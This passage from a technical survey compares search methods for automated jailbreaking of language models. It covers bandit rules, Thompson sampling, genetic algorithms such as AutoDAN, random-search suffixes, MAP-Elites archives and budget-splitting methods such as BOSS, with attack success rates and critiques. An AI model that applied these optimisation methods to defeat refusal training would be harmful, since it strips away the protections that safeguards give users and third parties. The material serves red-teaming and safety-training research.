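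Horal and colleagues also used the four rules to choose among ten categories of harmful request, keeping a separate record for each attack type. Each record had few trials per category, so UCB's bonuses outweighed the results, and UCB chose all ten categories almost equally often. Its attack success rate was 85%, compared with 84% for round-robin, 86.5% for Thompson sampling and 87.5% for epsilon-greedy. They picked epsilon-greedy for this task, but these differences are well within what chance could produce.

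### Thompson sampling with millions of options

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that predicts an option's success from its similarity to earlier ones. Each option pairs one of 50,500 harmful requests with one of 13,311 tactics for disguising it, and an attacker model turns the chosen pair into a prompt. There are about 672 million pairs, so the search will try most of them once or never, and keeping a separate record for each would be no use.

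Each trial has four steps:

1. The program draws 500 pairs at random.
2. A small neural network predicts each pair's success and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
3. For each pair, the program draws a number from a normal distribution with that average and spread, and picks the pair with the highest draw.
4. The attacker writes the prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer as 0 or 1, and the network learns from the result.

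The program blocks each successful pair from future trials. Otherwise, the search could raise its success rate by repeating one working pair. To keep succeeding, the search has to find new pairs that resemble the ones that worked.

The uncertainty of a prediction is its variance:

$$\sigma^2 = \lambda \sum_j \frac{g_j^2}{\lambda + S_j}$$

Here *g*ⱼ is how strongly the prediction for this pair depends on weight *j* of the network, and *S*ⱼ is the sum of *g*ⱼ² over all pairs tried so far. Predictions for similar pairs depend on many of the same weights, so trying one pair reduces the uncertainty about others like it.

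The setting λ controls how quickly the uncertainty shrinks. At the start, every *S*ⱼ is zero, so λ cancels out of the variance. Once every *S*ⱼ has reached 1, the variance is half its starting value if λ is 1, but only about 1% of it if λ is 0.01. A low λ therefore makes the search rely on its predictions sooner. The setting also affects learning, because it limits how far the network's weights can move from their starting values.

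With 500 pairs in each trial, even moderate uncertainty leads to a lot of exploration. Suppose one pair has a predicted success rate of 0.6 with no uncertainty, and the other 499 each have a prediction of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The number drawn for each of the 499 has only about a 2% chance of exceeding 0.6, but at least one of them almost always will, so the search would almost never pick the pair with the best prediction. Softmax selection has the same problem with large batches.

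Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials on each of three models and compared their method with WildTeaming, which combines requests and tactics at random. The low λ was 0.1 for Mistral 7B and 0.01 for the two Llama models. In the table, a lower similarity means the successful requests were more varied.

| Target | Rule | ASR | Different requests that succeeded | Similarity of successful requests |
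|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Random | 25.2% | 2,408 | 0.168 |
| | λ = 1 | 36.3% | 3,021 | 0.152 |
| | Low λ | 56.7% | 2,613 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3 70B | Random | 8.8% | 864 | 0.146 |
| | λ = 1 | 15.5% | 1,321 | 0.152 |
| | Low λ | 45.0% | 1,052 | 0.240 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Random | 18.3% | 1,763 | 0.164 |
| | λ = 1 | 24.7% | 2,240 | 0.155 |
| | Low λ | 55.8% | 1,900 | 0.240 |

The best λ depends on what the researcher wants to find. On Llama 3 70B, the low λ produced 4,500 successes from 1,052 requests, while the high λ produced 1,552 successes from 1,321 requests. A team that wants many examples for safety training might prefer the low λ, and a team that wants to know which requests the model fails on should prefer the high one. The low-λ search can keep returning to the same requests despite the block on repeats, because the block covers only exact pairs of request and tactic.

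With the low λ, concentration also increased over time. On Mistral 7B, the similarity of successful requests rose from 0.147 in the first 500 successes to 0.332 in the last batch. It stayed around 0.15 with the high λ.

The search chose the requests as well as the tactics, so its higher ASR may reflect a shift to requests that the model refuses less often rather than better attacks. A separate test on HarmBench fixed the request and let the trained network choose only the tactic. It succeeded on 100% of requests for Mistral 7B and 93.4% for Llama 3 70B, with up to 150 attempts per request. The test didn't compare the network with random choice of tactics, which would also have benefited from so many attempts.

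Thompson sampling itself may not matter much. When Zymet and colleagues replaced it with UCB on Mistral 7B, the final ASR was about 75%, compared with 78% for Thompson sampling at its best setting. Raising the number of pairs per trial from 500 to 1,000 or 1,500 didn't help. The choice of λ and the way the program represented texts as numbers had much larger effects. The network learned faster with representations that place texts of similar meaning close together.

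### One attempt or ten

In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) use a bandit rule to choose among ten attack styles, such as slang, role play and historical scenarios. They trained a separate version of Mistral 7B to write prompts in each style. A safety classifier scores the target's answers, and the bandit uses these scores to choose the next style.

The experiment compared UCB with an epsilon-greedy rule that picked a random style 10% of the time. It used about 104 AdvBench requests and a keyword test to identify successes. The table shows the ASR with one attempt per request and with ten attempts, where a request counts as a success if at least one of the ten succeeds.

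| Target | Epsilon-greedy, one attempt | UCB, one attempt | Epsilon-greedy, ten attempts | UCB, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.5% | 70.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 71.2% | 63.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 39.4% | 33.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 30.8% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.2% | 24.0% | 94.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.6% | 29.8% | 85.6% | 93.3% |

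Epsilon-greedy did better than UCB on five of the six models with one attempt. With ten attempts, UCB led on three models, tied on two and trailed on one. This makes sense because a single attempt should use the style with the best record, while ten attempts benefit from variety. However, there were so few requests that none of the individual gaps reaches two standard errors. The keyword test is lenient, so the scores near 100% probably overstate how often the models complied.

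Choosing the style adaptively seems to help less when the prompts are already good. On Llama 3.1 8B with one attempt, switching from random style choice to epsilon-greedy raised the ASR from 38.5% to 50.9% when an untrained Mistral 7B wrote the prompts, but only from 55.8% to 58.7% when the trained versions wrote them.

Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the styles a bandit chooses most often reveal where a model is weak. However, epsilon-greedy and UCB had the same most-used style on only one of the four models for which the paper reports their choices. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, epsilon-greedy used uncommon dialects for 71% of its prompts, while UCB used them for 10% and chose historical scenarios most often. On GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy chose slang most often, and UCB again chose historical scenarios. A rule that settles early can keep choosing the first style that works even if the model is more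 vulnerable to another, so a researcher who wants to map a model's weaknesses should test every style a similar number of times.

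## How do evolutionary methods keep a pool good and varied at once?

GPTFuzzer and similar methods extend one prompt at a time. An evolutionary method, or genetic algorithm, replaces most of its pool at every step and can build a new candidate from parts of two old ones. Combining candidates only helps if they differ, but choosing the best ones as parents makes the pool less varied.

### One generation

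A genetic algorithm starts with a pool of candidates, often random ones, and repeats a step known as a generation:

1. The program gives every member of the pool a score, its fitness. Higher is better, so a search that uses the target loss reverses its sign.
2. It chooses parents, favouring members with high fitness.
3. It recombines pairs of parents, an operation known as crossover. In the simplest form, it cuts both suffixes at the same random position and swaps the parts after the cut.
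4. It mutates the offspring, for example by replacing a random token.
5. It copies a few of the best members, the elites, into the next pool unchanged and fills the other places with offspring.

Crossover can get past a local minimum that stops greedy search. In the toy search about tea, "lamp soft seven" had a loss of 2.5, and reaching "river soft maybe", with a loss of 1.0, took two changes that each raised the loss on their own. Suppose a pool holds "river soft seven" (loss 3.1) and "lamp soft maybe" (2.7). Cutting both after the first word and swapping the ends produces "river soft maybe" in one step. This works only if the pool has kept both suffixes, which greedy selection would have discarded because they are worse than "lamp soft seven".

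Crossover also breaks up combinations that worked, because a token's effect depends on its neighbours. And it can't introduce a token that no member of the pool has. With ten suffixes in the pool, crossover can choose from at most ten tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Every other token has to come from mutation.

### How selection uses up variety

Selection pressure is how strongly a search favors the fitter members of its pool. Suppose a program starts with 64 different suffixes and, in each generation, keeps the better half and makes two copies of each survivor, without any mutation or crossover. After one generation the pool holds 32 different suffixes, then 16, 8, 4 and 2. After six generations it holds 64 copies of the suffix that was best at the start. Crossover between identical suffixes changes nothing, so a real search depends on mutation to replace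 the variety that selection removes.

Tournament selection favors the best members less strongly. The program draws two members at random, makes the fitter one a parent, and repeats this until it has enough parents. With 64 tournaments, the best member wins about two on average. Its copies would make up about 64% of the pool after six generations and nearly all of it after nine. Drawing more members for each tournament favors the fittest more strongly.

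Random draws can also miss the best member. A set of 64 tournaments of two leaves it out about 13% of the time. Keeping elites guarantees that the search doesn't lose its best candidate this way.

### A genetic search for universal suffixes

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, used a genetic algorithm to search for suffixes that work on many requests. The pool held 10, 20 or 30 suffixes, which started as random tokens, and each run lasted 100 generations. In each generation, the best fifth of the pool survived unchanged, and the winners of tournaments between two suffixes became the parents of the rest.

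Lapid and colleagues had black-box access to the model, so their search couldn't compute the target loss. They instead used an embedder, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The fitness of a suffix is the cosine similarity between the lists for the model's answer and the target answer, which begins "Sure, here is a". Identical texts have a similarity of 1. Two failed suffixes can get different scores, whereas a yes-or-no judge would give almost every random suffix a zero, and selection would have no basis for choosing between them. But an answer can resemble the target without being useful.

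Each suffix's fitness is measured on 50 requests, drawn at random again in every generation. Over a full run, a pool of 10 uses 50,000 queries and a pool of 30 uses 150,000. The scores are still noisy. If fitness were simply the share of requests that succeed, a suffix with a true rate of 50% would usually score between 36% and 64%. Chance would then decide many tournaments between similar suffixes, which weakens selection pressure. Elites are also rescored in each generation, which removes suffixes that scored well by luck, much as QROA does by querying its parent repeatedly.

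The targets were Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, both from 2023. Across 27 combinations of pool size, suffix length and embedder, the best suffix succeeded on 90.7% to 98.4% of unseen requests for Vicuna and 95.5% to 99.7% for Llama 2. Without a suffix, the rates were 0.6% and 16.3%, respectively.

These figures probably overstate what the search achieved. Lapid and colleagues had told the models beforehand to begin with "Sure, here is a" if they knew the answer and with "No, I don't" otherwise. They counted an answer as a success if it began with the first phrase and contained none of five refusal phrases, whatever else it said. The instruction and the lenient test probably also explain why Llama 2 was an easier target than Vicuna in their results, even though GCG succeeds far less often on Llama 2.

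The experiment gives little evidence about how large or varied a pool should be. Averaged over the other settings, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 95% on Vicuna and 98% on Llama 2 for all three pool sizes, even though the largest pool used three times as many queries as the smallest. These rates are so close to 100% that no setting had much room to do better. Lapid and colleagues report no run with a different selection rule or without crossover.

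*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) searches for suffixes to attack Jev, a commercial model that answers multiple-choice questions about a document with probabilities instead of text. The program starts each generation with 16 suffixes, makes 64 new ones through small word edits, and keeps the best 16 of all 80. It chooses parents by rank, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter. If the weights run from 16 for the best suffix to 1 for the worst, the best is chosen as the parent about 12% of the time, however far ahead its score is.

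The starting text changed Jev's answer on at most 7% of documents in any of the 12 data sets, so most of the later success came from the search. One universal suffix per data set, scored by its average effect on ten documents, changed the answers on 43% of unseen documents. On two data sets, the universal suffix worked on 50% and 63% of unseen documents, while separate searches for single documents succeeded only 5% of the time. QROA and the experiments by Liao and Sun had similar results with chatbots. Scoring a suffix on several inputs may steer the search away from suffixes that slightly improve the score on one input but lead to no further improvement, although scoring on ten documents takes ten queries instead of one.

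### AutoDAN recombines sentences and words

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) evolves whole readable prompts instead of suffixes. It starts from a prompt that internet users wrote by hand to get around refusals, and GPT-4 rewrites it to fill the first pool with varied versions. The fitness is the target loss with its sign reversed, so the method needs the model's probabilities but not its gradients.

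The best 10% of the pool survive unchanged. To fill the remaining places, the program draws parents by softmax selection at a temperature of 1, so lower-loss candidates have less of an advantage as the losses in the pool get closer together.

AutoDAN recombines prompts at two levels, sentences and words. At the sentence level, two parent prompts exchange sentences at up to five breakpoints. At the word level, the program gives each word a score, which is the mean of the word's previous score and the average fitness of the prompts that now contain it. For example, if "kindly" had a score of −3.5 and now appears in two prompts with fitness −2 and −3, the prompts' average is −2.5 and the word's new score is −3.0. The program then tends to replace words with higher-scoring near-synonyms. The word step runs five times for each sentence step.

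The word scores spread useful words through the pool quickly, but they also make the prompts more alike. A word can also get a high score just because it appears in a good prompt.

Mutation adds little variety. GPT-4 rewrites each offspring with a probability of 1%, or about one rewrite per generation in a pool of 100, so nearly all the variety has to be in the first pool. When Liu and colleagues filled that pool by swapping in random synonyms instead of using GPT-4's rewrites, the attack success rate on 100 requests fell from 51% to 33%.

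The main ablation tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 520 AdvBench requests without a system prompt (the instructions a developer can place before the conversation). The second, third and fourth rows each add one part to the row above.

| Version | ASR, keyword test | ASR, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm with a plain starting prompt | 27.3% | 28.1% |
| With the hand-written starting prompt | 41.5% | 42.1% |
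| With rewriting by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 58.5% |
| With word scores | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| GCG, for comparison | 45.4% | 43.1% |

By the keyword test, the starting prompt and GPT-4's rewriting each added about 14 points, three times as much as the word scores added. The search still mattered a great deal, because the hand-written prompt alone succeeded only 2.3% of the time.

Liu and colleagues say the version without word scores gets stuck in a local minimum. Its loss soon stops falling, while the full version keeps improving. But a lower loss didn't always bring more success. As rated by GPT-4, the version without word scores was slightly more successful on two other open models from 2023, at 95.0% against 91.7% on Vicuna and 94.6% against 93.7% on Guanaco.

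The prompts also transferred better than GCG's suffixes. Prompts found on Llama 2 succeeded on 73% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 14% for GCG, but neither method reached 1% on GPT-4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the genetic algorithm performs poorly on Llama 2 when the model has a strong system prompt.

### Random search with a pool of one

A search can succeed without a varied pool. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion use a single suffix of 25 tokens and no gradients. At each step, the program randomly changes a few neighbouring tokens and keeps the change only if it makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure". A run lasts up to 10,000 steps, and the program can restart up to ten times, but one run is usually enough.

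This search never accepts a worse suffix, yet the full attack succeeded on all 50 AdvBench requests for most of the models tested, which date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 judged the responses, and only its highest grade counted as a success.

The attack also uses a long template, which comes before the suffix. The team wrote it by hand, adjusting its rules one at a time while watching the probability of "Sure". The program can also start its search on a hard request from a suffix that worked on an easier one, which the paper calls self-transfer. The results below separate these parts where the paper does.

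| Model | Template alone | With random search | With self-transfer too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, template made for it | 72% | not reported | 100% |

The team didn't run random search on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the 100% there isn't evidence of how well the search works. On the Llama models, the template never worked by itself, so the search was necessary, but it is unclear how well the search would have done without the template. On GPT-4o, the standard template scored 0%, and adding random search hardly helped until the team wrote a new template.

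The template made the largest difference on R2D2, which the HarmBench team had trained to resist GCG. Random search with self-transfer raised the ASR from 8% to only 12%. A template with a different structure reached 90% without any search, and adding the search raised the ASR to 100%.

Self-transfer, like keeping elites, helps because the search builds on a suffix that has already proved useful. QROA also improved when it started from suffixes that had worked before. A restart instead discards all of the run's progress to explore a new region.

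Keeping only one suffix is riskier when scores are noisy. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times at temperature zero, and the log-probability of the top token varied between about −0.66 and −0.54. If the program keeps a lucky score as the one to beat, it will reject real improvements. The genetic algorithm of Lapid and colleagues avoids this by rescoring its elites in every generation.

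### A grid that keeps different failures apart

The methods so far aim to find a suffix or prompt that works. A developer who wants to repair a model needs to find many different failures, which takes more exploration.

Suppose attempts make the model fail half the time in one category of request and 5% of the time in each of nine others. A search that makes 1,000 attempts in the easy category finds about 500 failures, all in that category. Spreading the attempts evenly finds only about 95, but probably some in every category. A search that leaves each category after its first failure needs only about 182 attempts on average to cover all ten. More failures in the easy category add little for a developer who wants to cover every category, so a high failure rate there is a reason to search the others.

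Quality-diversity algorithms organize the pool to keep it both good and varied. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses one called MAP-Elites, which arranges the pool as a grid, the archive, and keeps only the best prompt found for each cell. In the paper's main experiment, ten kinds of risk and ten styles of attack give 100 cells. The algorithm compares a new prompt only with the one already in its cell, so a very strong prompt can't replace a weak one in another cell.

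Each step works as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, with the same chance for every prompt.
2. It picks a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
3. A language model rewrites the parent to fit the destination, first changing the kind of risk and then the style.
4. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the parent. Otherwise it sends the new prompt to the target model.
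5. A judge model compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and the prompt with the more unsafe answer keeps the cell.

Choosing the parent therefore adds no selection pressure. That pressure comes from competition within each cell, while the choice of destination directs the search to cells where it has done badly.

The team also used the method to find trivia questions that a model answers wrongly, with a grid of topics, question words and question lengths. A question about when a bridge opened might become one about when a film came out. Adapting existing questions in this way filled 97% of the cells with an average fitness of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 for a version that wrote every question from scratch.

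In the safety experiments, the full method did better than two simplified versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that could only improve a prompt within its own cell. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that a prompt from one category can lead to a successful one in another.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked on Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna-7B. These rates aren't comparable with those of a suffix search, because Rainbow Teaming writes its own requests and can replace one that the model refuses with another from the same category. On a fixed set of 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, it succeeded on only 7 according to that benchmark's classifier and 41 according to another. PAIR, a method in which an attacker model keeps refining a single prompt, succeeded on 1 and 11 respectively, with the same model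 writing its prompts.

Different labels don't guarantee different prompts, since small variations of one successful prompt can fill the whole grid. Removing the similarity check in the fourth step raised the ASR from 92% to 99% but made the prompts much more alike. Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the prompts share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

The varied prompts were useful for training. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse 1,200 of them, and the attack success rate on a fixed set of 300 others fell from 92% to 0.3%. A fresh search, which could adapt its prompts to the retrained model, still reached 39%.

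Later work changes how many prompts each cell keeps and how variety is measured. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt in a cell whose score passes a threshold, so a cell can hold several starting points. *T-MAP* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to AI agents that use tools. Methods that learned only from their own earlier attempts or from a single cell had little success against these agents, consistent with Rainbow Teaming's results. *T-MAP* also warns that filling many cells doesn't prove variety, and counts how many different sequences of tool calls the attacks produce.

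### Archives and separate species at equal budgets

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) gave MAP-Elites and several other methods 15,000 queries each. Their grid has 625 cells, arranged by how indirect a prompt's request is and how much authority the prompt claims. Two judge models score each answer from 0 to 1, and a cell counts as a failure if its score is above 0.5. TAP resembles PAIR but explores a tree of prompts.

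| Method | Llama 3 8B, failing cells | Llama 3 8B, highest score | GPT-OSS-20B, failing cells | GPT-OSS-20B, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 370 | 1.00 | 146 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 291 | 1.00 | 73 | 1.00 |
| TAP | 255 | 1.00 | 68 | 1.00 |
| Random search | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 0.97 |

For a researcher who needs a single failure, the four methods are nearly equal, and even random search is good enough. For one who wants many kinds of failure, MAP-Elites found twice as many as PAIR on GPT-OSS-20B. (GCG is missing from the table because its reported figures contradict each other, with 173 failing cells on Llama 3 but only about 45 cells filled.)

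The comparison favours MAP-Elites, though, because the grid that guides its search is also used to measure success. Half of its mutations are meant to move a prompt along one of the grid's two axes, while PAIR and TAP are designed to find one prompt that works. A fairer test would count failures by a property that no method uses during its search. On a third model, GPT-5 Mini, no method found a failing cell. The highest score was exactly 0.50 for every method that ran, so the result may partly reflect the scoring scale.

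A search can also keep its pool varied without fixing the categories in advance. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) groups similar prompts into species while the search runs. Parents normally come from the same species. If the best score hasn't improved for five generations, the program can switch to exploration and combine prompts from three species chosen at random. A species can't supply any more parents after seven generations without improving, counting only the generations in which it supplied them.

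The experiment compared two ways of measuring similarity between prompts and two ways of grouping them into species. Similarity was either the distance between embeddings or a model's estimate of whether two prompts imply each other. A new prompt joined a species either because it was close to the species' best member or because a chain of similar prompts connected it to the rest. The experiment also included a single pool without species. Each version had ten runs of 2,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 8B, and a moderation tool scored the answers to the 50 best prompts.

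| Version | Median score | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|
| Single pool | 0.60 | none |
| Embeddings, close to the best member | 0.69 | 89 |
| Embeddings, chains | 0.80 | 55 |
| Implication, close to the best member | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| Implication, chains | 0.80 | 2 |

All four versions with species scored higher than the single pool, but the results varied widely between runs. With embeddings, the 95% interval for the advantage of chains over closeness to the best member was −0.11 to 0.22. One of the two highest scores came from a version with only two species, and the larger one typically held more than 99% of the grouped prompts. That version was nearly a single pool, so keeping many species apart can't explain its high score.

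The number of species was also a poor guide to variety. In every version, the 50 best prompts became more alike as the search went on, and Shelar and Desell found no consistent advantage for either way of forming groups. The two versions with the same score differed in the topics they covered. With embeddings and chains, the best prompts of 21 species scored above 0.9 and covered 20 topics. With implication and chains, 70 prompts outside any species scored above 0.9 but covered only seven topics, and 34 of them were associated with the same starting prompt.

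## Is a fixed budget better spent on one long search or on several short ones?

A researcher with a budget of 500 steps can spend it all on one run or divide it among several. If each of *n* independent runs succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose one run of 500 steps succeeds 44% of the time. Ten runs of 50 steps match it if each succeeds about 5.6% of the time, because the chance that all ten fail is then 0.944¹⁰, or 56%.

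Whether short runs reach that rate depends on when runs tend to succeed. If every step had the same chance of success, dividing the budget would make no difference. Restarts help when that chance falls as a run goes on, as it does once a greedy search stalls, but they hurt when a run needs many steps before it can succeed. For example, if no run ever succeeds before step 60, ten runs of 50 steps will all fail.

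On some models, a longer search adds very little. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes attacks on models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. Standard GCG failed on most test cases, even though it could spend thousands of steps on each. A variant that also attacked saved versions of the model from earlier in its training did much better, and almost half of its successes took fewer than 1,000 steps in total. Standard GCG lacks access to those earlier versions, so the result shows that more steps didn't help, but not that restarts would have.

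### Runs that fail together

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Ten runs from the same starting suffix are not, because a poor start can make them all fail. Hayase and colleagues found that the starting point made a large difference to greedy search.

Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose short runs succeed 11.2% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 5.6%, but ten runs per request solve 35% of requests instead of 44%. At the extreme, if 5.6% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, ten runs solve no more requests than one.

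Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, looked for this effect in repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over prompts improved much more slowly on most models, following a power law:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}@k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

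Here ASR@*k* is the ASR with *k* attempts per request, and *a* and *b* are constants. When the ASR is high, the left side is close to the share of requests still unsolved. With *b* = 0.5, four times as many attempts only halve that share. A few very hard requests cause the slowdown. On Llama 3 8B, every prompt succeeded within the budget, so there were no such requests, and the ASR rose faster than a power law.

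Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law and adds another source of correlation. An attacker can make *N* random variants of a request and sample *M* answers to each. Answers to the same variant tend to succeed or fail together, so

$$\mathrm{ASR}@(N,M) = \Big\langle 1 - \big[\big\langle (1-p)^M \big\rangle_{\text{variants}}\big]^N \Big\rangle_{\text{requests}}$$

where the angle brackets are averages and *p* is the success rate of one variant of one request. Suppose 10% of the variants of a request work half the time and the others never work. With 100 queries, trying 100 variants once each succeeds 99% of the time. Trying ten variants ten times each succeeds only 65% of the time, because all ten may be bad.

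In Biroli's model the exponent *b* rises slowly with *N*, so a fixed power law would make a target look safer at large budgets than it is. Predictions he made from up to 100 variants held for as many as 10,000. He tested five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly with random noise added to the input. His theory excludes iterative searches such as GCG.

### Stopping the weak runs early

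Dividing the budget equally gives hopeless runs as many steps as good ones. The bet-and-run strategy makes several short runs and continues only the best. Friedrich, Kötzing and Wagner (2016), in *A Generic Bet-and-run Strategy for Speeding Up Traveling Salesperson*, tested it on two classic problems: finding a short route through many cities, and finding a small set of points that touches every link in a network. The table gives the average ranks of five strategies, where 1 is best, among 11 strategies at the small budget and 14 at the large one, which was ten times bigger.

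| Strategy | Routes, small budget | Routes, large budget | Networks, small budget | Networks, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 8.1 | 13.7 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| 4 runs of 25%, none continued | 8.2 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 4 runs of 10%, best continued | 1.7 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 10 runs of 4%, best continued | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 40 runs of 1%, best continued | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

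The best number of runs depended on the budget, but a single run never did well. On the route problem, a single run ranked nearly last with the large budget. With little time, 40 runs on that problem were each too short to show which was worth continuing.

Successive halving eliminates runs repeatedly instead of once. It divides the budget equally among rounds, gives every surviving run the same number of steps in a round, and then drops the worse half. With eight runs and a budget of 480 steps, each of the three rounds gets 160 steps. Eight runs get 20 steps each, four get another 40, and two get another 80. The winner has then run for 140 steps, compared with 60 if the budget were split equally among all eight runs.

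The method was designed for noisy rewards. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) shows that it also works without that assumption. This matters here because a white-box loss has no noise but changes as the run continues. *Hyperband* (2016) lets the researcher choose what fraction of the runs to keep at each cut, with a default of one third.

All these methods depend on early rankings resembling late ones. Otherwise, they can discard the candidate that would have finished best, as *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) warns. Suppose run A has a loss of 1.8 after 30 steps and would end at 1.5, while run B has a loss of 2.0 and would end at 0.9. A researcher who continues only the leader at step 30 drops B. Starting fewer runs gives each more time before they are compared, but makes it less likely that a good one is among them. *On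 Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) calls this trade-off the main concern in using successive halving.

### BOSS: ten short runs and four survivors

Xiao and colleagues apply the same idea to universal suffixes in a method called BOSS, for Breadth-Oriented Suffix Search:

1. The program runs GCG ten times for 30 steps, always from the same starting suffix but with different random draws.
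2. It picks four of the ten resulting suffixes as parents.
3. It continues each parent for 50 steps.
4. It chooses the final suffix from all 14, the ten from the short runs and the four continued ones.

The total is 500 steps, but no suffix results from more than 80 of them. BOSS drops runs only once and keeps 40% of them, slightly fewer than halving would keep.

Within a run, GCG still minimises the average loss over the training requests. BOSS changes how the program chooses parents and the final suffix. Xiao and colleagues argue that the average is misleading, because it can keep falling on account of requests where the suffix already works while the loss on harder requests doesn't improve. They therefore also measure the average loss on the harder half of the requests and the coverage, the share of requests with a loss below a threshold.

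Suppose suffix A has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7 on four requests, and suffix B has losses of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. A has the lower average loss, 1.00 against 1.05, but B has the lower average on the harder half, 1.15 against 1.90. With a loss threshold of 1.5, B covers all four requests and A covers three.

Coverage works as a gate that admits only suffixes close to the highest coverage in the pool. The program then rescales both losses so that the best suffix in the pool gets 0 and the worst gets 1, and ranks the admitted suffixes by

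$$S = 0.45\,\bar L_{\text{average}} + 0.20\,\bar L_{\text{hard}}$$

where a lower score is better. If A and B were the whole pool, A would score 0.20 and B 0.45, so A would win despite its failure on the fourth request. Only the coverage gate could stop it. The hard-request loss has less than half the weight of the average, and the gate may matter more than either. Xiao and colleagues don't report the threshold or how far below the best coverage a suffix may fall, so it is hard to tell.

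The experiment used 20 HarmBench requests to optimise suffixes with Llama 2 7B Chat and 200 to test them, with three random seeds. It also covered GJO, which loosens the objective, and I-GCG, which adds more varied targets, edits several tokens at once and starts from easier requests. Two partial versions of BOSS keep the ten runs. One uses the new selection method only to choose the parents, the other uses it only to choose the final suffix, and both use average loss for the remaining choice.

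| Base method | One long run | New selection for parents | New selection for final suffix | Full BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 55.0% | 65.2% | 78.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 82.7% |

With GCG, the average ASR on seven other models rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. ASR rose from 43.3% to 80.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 5.8% to 7.2% on Gemma 7B. Some of the paper's averages don't match its figures for each model. The seven rates for full BOSS with GCG average 68.7%, and the discrepancy for GJO with the new parent selection is more than five points.

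The improvement over GCG is large compared with the variation between seeds, which was 3.5 points or less. But the baseline is uncertain, since GCG got 30.8% in the TACS experiment on the same model with the same number of requests, steps and candidates per step.

### Was it the breadth?

The paper's experiments don't test breadth alone, although its title attributes the results to breadth. Such a test would need ten runs with average loss for both choices, and the results don't include that combination.

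The other rows allow a rough estimate of the effect of breadth alone. With GCG, adding the new parent selection to the new final selection raises the ASR by 13.5 points, from 65.2% to 78.7%. If it added the same amount without the new final selection, ten runs with average loss throughout would score 55.0 minus 13.5, or 41.5%, slightly below the 43.7% for one long run. The same calculation gives 42.0% for I-GCG, well above its baseline of 29.8%, and 56.9% for GJO, below its baseline of 64.3%. The effects of the two changes may not simply add, but on this estimate breadth alone helps one method out of three.

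Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of initial runs while keeping the total at 500 steps. Average transfer was higher with several runs than with one and often peaked around ten. This is better evidence for breadth, but a larger pool also gives the selection method more to choose from. More runs also leave fewer steps for continuation, since 16 runs of 30 steps each would use 480 of the 500.

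A better control would apply the new selection method to the 500 incumbents of one long run. Zou and colleagues saw transfer decline in the second half of a long run, and Liao and Sun found many working suffixes among those GCG had passed over. A single run may therefore contain much better suffixes than its last one. BOSS also stops every line of search after at most 80 steps. That alone could improve transfer by avoiding the late decline, and a single run of 80 steps would test this.

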